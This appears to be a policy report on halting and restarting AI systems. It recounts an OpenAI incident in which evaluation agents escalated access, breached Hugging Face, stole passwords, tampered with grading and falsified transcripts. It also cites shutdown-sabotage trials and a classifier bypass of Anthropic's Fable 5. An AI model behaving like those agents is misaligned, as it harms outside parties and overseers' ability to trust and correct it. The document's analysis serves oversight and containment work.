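| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
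| 5 July | The store had crashed under heavy use, and responders found an intruder's administrator account | Staff took the store offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' passwords and began a rebuild |
| 7 July | The rebuilt store was running | Security evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
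| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Staff began investigating |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and contained the agents |

On 27 June OpenAI knew enough to stop the run and was able to, but staff wrongly decided to let it continue. They had found agents using an unapproved message board to move through the network, and judged that the evaluation could go on. Strange activity is easy to explain away during a test of hacking skills.

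By 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders treated the event as a break-in to one piece of software, repaired the software and resumed testing. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face, meanwhile, had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Perez counts four days before OpenAI traced the source, which matches the gap between Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. But OpenAI took 23 days from the alert on 27 June to understand what its agents were doing.

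Saved files revealed the connection between the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents had stored the files in an outside account, and OpenAI preserved them before removing them. The files contained Hugging Face passwords, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's software store. The companies had spoken on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim. A standing arrangement to compare network addresses and account names after any serious intrusion might have revealed the connection that day.

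The delay also gave other agents time to act. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), that day five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Once agents have seen the code overseers use for grading, or changed the settings around it, staff can no longer assume that a good score means good behaviour.

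### What the outside investigation added

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the source of much of what the public knows about the agents' motives. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning.

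Many of the agents that began to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these answers, because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to replace the target software, alter the transcripts or tamper with the grading. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to look for clues about the scorer. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

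The agents also falsified some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made some of its commands look like different ones. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but an investigator who relied on transcripts alone would have believed some false entries.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to their investigation. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also knew the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

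The scope of the researchers' work matters most for a study of oversight. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. The researchers could explain in detail why agents attacked Hugging Face, but the account of why staff let the run continue on 27 June comes only from OpenAI. An outside inquiry into an oversight failure should have the power to interview the overseers and to read their messages as well as the agents'.

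### Who declares a failure

A company that judges whether its own system has crossed the threshold holds most of the evidence and bears most of the cost of stopping. No published evidence suggests that commercial pressure influenced the decision of 27 June. But a trigger that depends on the company's judgement fails if that judgement is wrong, even through an honest mistake.

Many laws nevertheless rely on such triggers. The EU, for example, requires companies to suspend a high-risk system they have reason to think is dangerous. In Perez's survey, only Korea's emergency power and Vietnam's power over older systems depend on risk and have someone other than the company assess it.

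Reporting laws help less than they might. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies what the office that receives a report should do with it. Both laws require developers to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

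It can be unclear who inside an AI company should decide to pause or restrict a system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a typical AI developer, modelled from published safety frameworks, regulations and other public material. The published governance structure named no one with the authority to make that decision. It named a role that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. Companies may have such people without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

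After the incident, OpenAI changed its procedure and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. If those staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the run.

This is an improvement, but it still allows up to an hour of activity. In July the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator control over several groups of machines, so stopping them within an hour would have been fast enough, but it might not be for a quicker system. Carlucci and colleagues make the more general point that a correct order to stop has no value if it arrives after the harm.

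OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, a different tool had alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. The claim depends on models continuing to write down revealing thoughts.

Experience in other fields suggests that rules and authority are not enough to make people act. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites research showing that they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases. The industry responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove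 that the campaign worked, but reminders take little effort to provide.

An oversight body can make declaring a failure depend less on courage or judgement by listing events that automatically count as one, such as an agent using a password nobody issued to it, an agent communicating through an unapproved channel, or a log no longer arriving. A third party can verify each of these without waiting for the developer to admit a mistake.

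Hospitals and banks should be able to start the process too, since they often see problems before the developer does. EU law requires them to report a serious incident to the provider first. Perez proposes that they tell the provider and the authority at the same time, and that the authority must respond to credible evidence with a reasoned decision by a deadline.

### Six places to halt an agent

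An AI model produces only text and requests. An ordinary program turns those requests into actions, using the passwords it holds for email accounts, databases and payment systems. Responders can therefore stop an agent without its cooperation by revoking a password or cutting a connection.

The people containing a system shouldn't rely on telling it to stop. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. These situations were artificial, but the rate of resistance in a set of more realistic scenarios was about 16 per cent, which is still too high for a safety control.

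Perez identifies six places where people can halt a running agent.

| Place | What a halt there does | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Blocks a particular tool | The program can retry or find another route | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | Ends that copy of the program | A new copy can start elsewhere | Company using the agent, or a cloud company |
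| The servers running the model | Ends answers to the program's requests | The program and any actions under way | Model provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing hardware | Machines already in use, because export controls cover only purchases | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Shuts down the equipment | Effects elsewhere, and the logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

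Containment can also target the channel through which agents communicate, as the July incident showed. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 sections of the software store that agents had used for messages. Cutting such a channel won't stop any individual agent, but it prevents each one from building on what the others have learned.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose a company's agent has begun sending fraudulent payments and has 200 more in a queue. If the company stops the model first, the program that sends the payments will keep working through the queue. Cutting the power first would stop the payments, but the company may lose the record of which ones were already sent.

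A better sequence starts with the bank blocking the agent's access so no more money can leave. Staff then copy the queue and the logs, shut down the program and prevent it from restarting elsewhere. After stopping the model as well, they can cancel any payments the bank has received but not completed.

This sequence assumes that the agent won't react. If it might, each step could warn it, so the people who control the different places where it can be stopped should act at the same moment, which requires a plan agreed beforehand. None of the laws and standards Perez surveyed provide for halting an agent at several places at once, and none in force cover the servers, the processors or the power supply. Perez therefore proposes that, before the agent goes into use, an interruption plan should bind every party whose help would be needed to stop it.

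The plan also needs someone to confirm that each halt has worked. By 23 July, staff at OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models. Six days later the company found and shut down another version.

### Why containment comes before removal

Responders can contain a system by cutting off its access to networks and machines, even before they understand it. Removing the threat takes longer because they first have to find its cause and every place it has spread to. Gruetzemacher puts containment first because the damage would otherwise keep growing while they search.

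Containment should then stay in place until the threat is gone. If responders relax it early, they have to start over, possibly against a system that has learned from its first attempt. In Gruetzemacher's most elaborate example, a hostile AI hides pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the AI. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a quiet network doesn't prove that the threat is gone.

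OpenAI's experience in early July was a milder version of the same problem. On 5 July its staff contained the damage to the software store, and over the next day they fixed the faults they had found, but they had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during weeks when the message board and forbidden internet access were available, and its agents soon found new ways to get both. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet just after midnight. The access material that other agents used on 19 July was also left over from the earlier activity.

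OpenAI went much further on 20 July. It ended the ExploitGym runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research environment. It also began rebuilding the affected machines from scratch, which is slower than repairing them but doesn't depend on finding every hidden change.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" while people check whether the threat is gone. Replacing all the affected equipment would give more confidence, but would be enormously expensive for anything larger than a single company's network. Responders could also leave some restrictions in place permanently. The formal conditions for resuming service are a separate decision that people should make before an emergency.

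### Circuit breakers, escalation and false alarms

A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading leaves its permitted range. An AI operator could limit how many files an agent may delete in a minute, and suspend the agent when it exceeds that limit. Breakers suit failures in which systems interact too quickly for people to follow. Cutting the connection between the systems ends the problem, and staff can reset the breaker after finding the cause.

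Escalation is slower and more deliberate. Officials begin with a narrow measure, such as isolating one system. If that fails, they move to wider ones, such as disconnecting networks or cutting power. More senior people must approve each step. Gruetzemacher borrows this approach from nuclear strategy and recommends it for an AI system that is working against its overseers. Each measure stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because a hostile system could exploit an automatic reset.

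Escalation can be too slow. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes but before it spreads, when it is far easier to stop than it will be later. Officials who seek approval one step at a time could miss that period. It makes more sense to automate small, reversible measures, even against a suspected adversary, and to keep human approval for measures that would hurt the public. OpenAI is moving in this direction, with tools that would end an evaluation if alerted staff don't respond.

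How much to automate depends on the cost of false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the cost of stopping needlessly, and *M* the cost of failing to stop a real failure. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If pausing a research run needlessly costs $50,000 and missing a real intrusion costs $10 million, the company should pause when the alarm has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. For a regional power grid, a needless shutdown might cost $1 billion and a missed failure $2 billion, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent.

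Even a good monitor's alarm may not meet the higher threshold. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of these failures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of normal runs, then 10,000 runs will produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. Each alarm therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify pausing a research run but far too low to justify shutting down a power grid. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has reliable ones for rare AI failures.

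The formula also leaves out the staff time and attention that false alarms take up. If each takes half an hour to check, 100 of them take 50 hours of skilled work, and staff who have dismissed 99 may not look closely at the next. An operator should therefore count how often its breakers trip for no reason, and improve the monitor before people begin to bypass it.

Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe. The exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for when people can no longer act themselves. Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged breaker disconnects the system. That is a sound default for a research run, but disconnecting software that a hospital uses to treat patients is safe only if the hospital can manage without it.

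### Keeping essential services running during a stop

An official who believes that stopping an AI system will close hospitals is likely to hesitate, and may be right to. The ability to stop a system therefore depends partly on whether the people who rely on it can cope without it. Gruetzemacher makes this argument about emergency shutdowns in general, and recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power so that fear of the harm a shutdown would cause doesn't keep leaders from ordering one.

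Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, much lower than normal, during an AI interruption. A hospital would have to sort patients by urgency, a bank to authorise payments, and a water company to keep water flowing. Each sector would set its own minimum. US rules already require all these kinds of organisation to have emergency or recovery plans, but according to Perez, none requires them to be able to provide the service without AI.

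A plan for minimum service should specify how long staff can sustain the service, as well as its level. Suppose a hospital could sort patients by hand for three days, a bank could approve payments with fixed rules for two, and a water company could run its pumps manually for 12 hours before its few trained operators needed rest. An order that stopped the same AI model in all three would begin to endanger people after 12 hours. The overseer could exempt the water company, but the suspect model would then keep running its pumps. Training more operators in advance would be safer.

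Restoring a service can also take much longer than stopping the AI that disrupted it. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computers. The plants would need days to return to full capacity even after the agent was switched off. The loss itself is realistic, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

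Critical services may be getting less able to cope when an AI system is shut down. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. They expect it to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. AI also depends on power, water and telecommunications, so cutting electricity to a data centre might disable the software that another utility uses to keep its own supply going.

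The paper recommends that governments and businesses start applying now the established methods for introducing risky technology into critical systems. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper argues mainly for acting early. A water company can keep its manual controls and experienced operators fairly cheaply while it still has them, but once it has removed the controls and the operators have left, bringing them back may be too expensive.

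Some hazards need a simpler remedy. Perez gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The law could require makers of such equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone can use without a password. The control would not help with a fraudulent payment, but it would work even if the network, the agent and the official overseer had all failed.

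### Delaying actions that cannot be undone

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Perez therefore recommends delayed finality, an interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank might hold a large transfer for a day, a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable for a month, and an email system might wait before sending a message. If somebody detects a failure during the interval, an authorised person can cancel the action.

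A delay on an agent's actions has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. Suppose an agent makes fraudulent transfers at a steady rate and the bank holds each one for 24 hours. If staff discover the fraud after 20 hours, they can cancel every transfer. If they take 30 hours, the transfers from the first six hours, a fifth of the total, will already have gone through. If they take 20 days, the hold saves only the last day's transfers and 95 per cent of the money is lost. Delays therefore work well against a fast agent that people are watching, but poorly when a failure goes unnoticed.

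Someone other than the agent must enforce the delay before deleted data is permanently erased. The coding agent that wiped a company's production database would have done less harm if the data had remained recoverable, but an agent with full administrator access could also have deleted the backup. The storage company should therefore keep the backup under a password that the agent has never had.

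Delays would be harmful in some cases, such as when a patient needs a drug immediately or a family could lose the house they are buying because a payment arrives late. Perez would limit the rule to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. Each exception gives an agent a way around the hold, so urgent requests should go to a person who can confirm them through a separate channel, such as a phone call to the ward.

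Delayed finality can't recover information that has already leaked. In July the agents copied private data and passwords from Hugging Face, and no one could undo that exposure. Hugging Face could still make a stolen password useless by replacing it, and it had replaced at least two before OpenAI knew that its own agents had taken them.

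## Deciding when a stopped AI system may resume

Once people have contained an AI system, they come under pressure to switch it back on, and the law gives them little help in deciding when. Perez found no AI governance instrument that states who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. A restart procedure has to answer five questions:

1. What was wrong with the system or its oversight?
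2. What evidence shows that the repair works?
3. Who certifies that the evidence is good enough?
4. In what stages does operation return?
5. What would cause a new stop?

Perez would have every emergency stop order specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them. Settling this early is better because a stop gives both sides new interests. The operator loses money every day, so it has reason to argue for easy conditions. The official who ordered the stop may look foolish for lifting it quickly, or may be tempted to hold out for unrelated concessions.

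The most prominent AI restart so far, of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, happened before anyone had settled how to decide when a stopped system may resume.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber-defenders.

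Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the classifiers. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about what was wrong. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. It said no developer could release a new model if such a finding justified withdrawing one. Officials thought Amazon's findings proved a threat to national security.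 One of them called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

The legal grounds also differed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a power over emerging technologies and on the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

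Each of these explanations calls for a different repair. A better classifier would block the bypass, but keeping a hostile group from logging in would take stricter identity checks. Neither repair would satisfy officials who thought Anthropic had not taken them seriously. The choice of export controls added to the confusion, because export licensing determines who may receive a product and doesn't involve testing whether it has been fixed.

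The models returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and to the company's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners.

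| Question | Government's position | Anthropic's position | How well the process settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong? | Foreign military intelligence might exploit the models | A narrow bypass gave attackers nothing new | The two sides never agreed in public |
| What evidence shows the repair works? | An unpublished evaluation of the remaining risk | A new classifier blocks the reported technique | Well for that technique, poorly for others |
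| Who certifies? | The Commerce Secretary | Officials following a process set by law | The certifier was clear, but the standard was not |
| In what stages? | Approved defenders first, the public later | Complied, and pressed for wider access | The order made sense, but nobody published the conditions for moving on |
| What would cause a new stop? | Changed circumstances or broken commitments | A severe bypass, judged on a shared scale | Too vaguely for a company to predict |

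The evidence of repair is better than the table may suggest, but it covers only one technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic expects people to find other techniques. The company also tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the repair removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

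The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the testers considered both extremely strong. If the old safeguards were strong, the test results alone can't explain why the government needed to stop the models in June or why it could release them in July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

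The same department ordered the stop, tested the repair and lifted the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. He also said that the government makes its own risk assessments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. A department may review its own decision well, but nobody outside can check whether it has.

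Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances.

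Anthropic is drafting a more specific proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. The government might have scored it higher, but the two sides would have been arguing about the same four measures. The scale needs outside review because the developers writing it would also be determining how often their own products have to stop.

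Perez points out that the episode followed a sensible course even though no statute required it: Anthropic withdrew the models and fixed the defect, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages. But this depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and because nobody published the standard Anthropic met, the next developer can't prepare to meet it.

### A reactor that stayed shut for two years

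The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shut down on 16 February 2002 for routine refuelling. On 6 March, workers found that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent inspectors within a week. On 13 March it listed six commitments that the operator, FirstEnergy, had to meet before restarting the plant. They included preserving the damaged parts as evidence, finding the cause, and checking the rest of the cooling system for similar damage.

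In April the NRC set up a special oversight panel under its existing procedure for plants with serious performance problems. The panel published a restart checklist in August and updated it three times as inspectors learned more. The checks covered much more than the lid, and FirstEnergy also had to work out why its engineers, managers and quality inspectors had missed the corrosion.

Investigators never fully established how the damage had developed. According to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), the explanation from the operator, FirstEnergy, was plausible, but no direct physical evidence confirmed the details. The NRC accepted the explanation because FirstEnergy was replacing the whole lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant.

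Near the end, the panel asked NRC staff for any remaining concerns and added them to its list of issues to resolve. Grobe (2004) then passed the panel's advice to senior officials in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*. James Caldwell, the NRC's regional administrator, approved the restart on 8 March 2004, just over two years after the shutdown. The people who had worked on the case for two years therefore recommended the restart but did not make the decision.

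The approval came with conditions. Independent assessors had to review the plant, including its safety culture, every year for five years. The special panel also stayed in charge until it was satisfied that the plant could keep operating safely.

Even so, the plant had to shut down again a day after restarting, because two valves didn't work. The campaign group Public Citizen complained in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown* that these valves had not been on the NRC's list of problems. The operator repaired them and began the start-up again on 26 March, with NRC staff watching around the clock. The lesson for AI is to treat the restart as another test, because even two years of inspections can miss a fault that appears as soon as the equipment runs.

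### An aircraft that needed several approvals

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators had grounded the aircraft worldwide by 13 March 2019 (AIAA, *737 Max Cleared to Fly by FAA*, 2020).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) eventually identified six design issues and one maintenance issue that Boeing had to correct, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*. Only three of the six design issues concerned the software behind the crashes, so the investigation had found problems beyond the one that grounded the aircraft.

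Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, lifted the grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but the aircraft could not return to service immediately. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the remaining steps. Airlines had to make the required changes to each aircraft and train their pilots. The FAA had to approve every US airline's training programme. It also inspected each aircraft built during the grounding, instead of leaving this to Boeing.

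The design, each copy of the product and each operator should be approved separately. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's scan-reading tool fixes the update that missed bleeds. A regulator might approve the new version, but the hospital would still have to confirm that it had installed that version and that its radiologists knew what the tool could still miss. An AI vendor can send a fix to every customer in minutes, which makes it easy to assume that the fix alone is enough.

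### A power grid that restarts in blocks

Most power stations can't restart on their own after a total blackout, because their pumps and controls need electricity from the grid. Operators therefore begin with the few that can, such as hydroelectric plants with batteries or diesel generators, or bring in power on a line from a neighbouring country. They use this power to start the next station and then connect customers in small blocks, which keeps supply and demand in balance. This produces several islands of working grid, which operators join only when their voltages and frequencies match.

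When a power grid is restarted after a blackout, the operator's control room decides when each step is safe. An outside body has no time to review every step, so it reviews the plan in advance. In North America, for example, a regional coordinator has to approve the restoration plans that grid operators write. After the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain's operator took about 15 hours to restore its transmission grid, using links to France and Morocco as well as its own hydroelectric plants.

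Connecting too many customers at once can black out a restored island of a power grid again. The risk is greatest just after a long outage, when refrigerators and heaters all switch on together and a neighbourhood draws more power than usual. Plans for restarting an AI system should likewise account for the backlog. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and has been off for ten days, 10,000 may be waiting. Releasing them all at once would overwhelm the people who check its work when they most need to check it carefully.

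### Where AI differs from reactors, aircraft and grids

Unlike a valve, some advanced models behave differently when they detect a test, as Rost argued, so a model could pass every check on the list and then fail in use. Testers can make this less likely by using copies of real requests and comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its logs from normal work, but they can't rule it out. A restart therefore also needs limits on the damage the system could do if the tests were wrong.

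Unlike a reactor, a stopped AI system may also have copies that survive elsewhere. A hostile system could have hidden them, as Gruetzemacher warns, or staff could have overlooked a version, as OpenAI's did in July. Before a restart, someone should list every known copy and replace every password the stopped system could have used.

A developer may update an AI system's model, classifiers or instructions several times a month, whereas an aircraft's design changes only through a formal process. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of each of these components and the tools the system may use. A significant change to any of them should require at least a short new check.

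Engineers may also be unable to explain why a model misbehaved. At Davis-Besse, the NRC didn't need a complete explanation once the operator had replaced the damaged part. An AI company could similarly return to an older model that people know well. This fixes the problem only if the older model lacks the fault, so the company still has to test for it.

Finally, stopping one AI model leaves its competitors available. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, passengers took other aircraft that didn't have its defect. But when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, people looking for software flaws could still use other models, which by Anthropic's account could do what Amazon had reported. How much this matters depends on the reason for the stop. If the worry is that criminals will misuse an ability, stopping one of several equally capable models achieves little, and officials should set the conditions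 for the whole industry. But if a particular model deletes its users' files, stopping it ends the harm even though other models are still available.

### A staged restart for a payments agent

Suppose investigators at the company whose agent sent fraudulent payments find that criminals had hidden instructions in invoices, and that the agent obeyed them by sending money to new accounts. Clerks were supposed to approve every payment, but their screens showed only the supplier's name and the amount. To fix both problems, the company stops the agent from changing account details and adds the account number to the clerks' screens, with a warning if it has changed.

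Next, the company has to decide which saved copy of its work the agent should resume from. The latest copy may contain the criminals' instructions. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document and later saves an edit that fails a check. After a crash, the agent should go back to the approved version. If it resumes from the failed edit, it may still repair the document and finish the job, so a good final result doesn't prove that the restart was sound. Zhang and Liu demonstrated this in 24 small file tasks with rules they had supplied, which shows that the error can happen but not how often it does.

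Restarting from a good saved copy is also not enough if the agent's next action is unsafe. If the company stopped the agent halfway through a payment, trying again might pay the supplier twice, so staff should first ask the bank whether the payment went through. The company should therefore resume from the last copy saved before the first malicious invoice, and have clerks work through the payments that were under way.

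The table sets out the rest of the restart. All figures are illustrative, including the company's normal volume of 1,000 payments a day. In every stage, staff mix in fake invoices containing hidden instructions, without telling the agent or the clerks which ones are fake.

| Stage | Condition for starting | Certifier | Exposure limit | Rollback trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of old invoices | Investigators can reproduce the fault; staff have replaced passwords and listed all copies | Head of internal audit | No connection to the bank | The agent directs any payment to a wrong account |
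| 2. A clerk approves each payment | No wrong accounts in 3,000 old invoices | Head of internal audit | 100 payments a day, up to $1,000 each | A clerk approves a fake invoice |
| 3. The agent pays alone, with a 24-hour hold | Clerks catch every fake for five days | Head of internal audit and the bank's fraud team | 300 payments a day, up to $1,000 each | A payment to an unverified account, or an hour of missing logs |
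| 4. Normal service | 3,000 payments in stage 3 without a fault | The board's risk committee, advised by an outside tester | 1,000 payments a day, up to $10,000 each | As in stage 3, or clerks fall behind on random checks |

The head of internal audit is a suitable certifier because that person doesn't run the agent and isn't responsible for the money it saves. Stage 2 tests the clerks as well as the agent because the company needs to know whether its oversight has recovered.

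The limits determine how much the company could lose if a certifier is wrong. The worst possible loss is $100,000 a day in stage 2 and $300,000 a day in stage 3, where the 24-hour hold also gives staff time to cancel bad payments. In stage 4 it is $10 million a day, so the board's risk committee makes the last decision and must get advice from outside the company. A cautious board might keep the hold for payments above $1,000.

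A run of good results also proves less than people tend to think. If the agent misdirects a share *p* of its payments, the probability that *n* payments in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 correct payments, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the agent misdirects fewer than about one in 1,000. At full volume, that could still mean one misdirected payment a day. To be equally confident of fewer than one a month, it would need about 90,000 correct payments in a row, which would take 90 days at full volume. Longer trials therefore can't replace payment limits, holds and random checks.

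The calculation is also valid only if later payments are like the earlier ones. They may not be if criminals wait until the agent can make larger payments, or if the agent is more careful when it detects a trial. The hidden fakes help with both problems, as long as they look real and continue after stage 4 begins.

When a trigger occurs, the agent should drop back to the previous stage immediately, without a meeting. If nobody can explain what happened, it should stop completely. Zhang and Liu also recommend limiting repeated recovery attempts. After two rollbacks, for example, the company might have to bring in an outside investigator or replace the agent. The company also has to keep enough clerks to take over the work, even in stage 4.

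### What delay costs

Critics of slow restarts object that stopping a system can also do harm, and the June case supports them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June through Anthropic's programme for defenders. The firms used it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. When Mythos 5 was withdrawn, they lost their strongest tool for two weeks, while attackers could keep using the tools they already had.

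US allies also complained about losing access. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said export controls cut off foreign governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. The European Commission had only recently gained access. Meanwhile, the Pentagon and other parts of the US government kept working with Anthropic's strongest models, according to officials and executives. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the episode might lead foreign governments and companies not to depend on American AI at all.

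These are good reasons to avoid unnecessary delay, but not to skip the checks. Another day of checking is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm by more than the day costs. Let *C* be the cost of one more day without the system, including the cost to defenders, and *L* the loss if the failure happens again. The extra day is worth it if it lowers the probability of a repeat by more than:

*C* ÷ *L*

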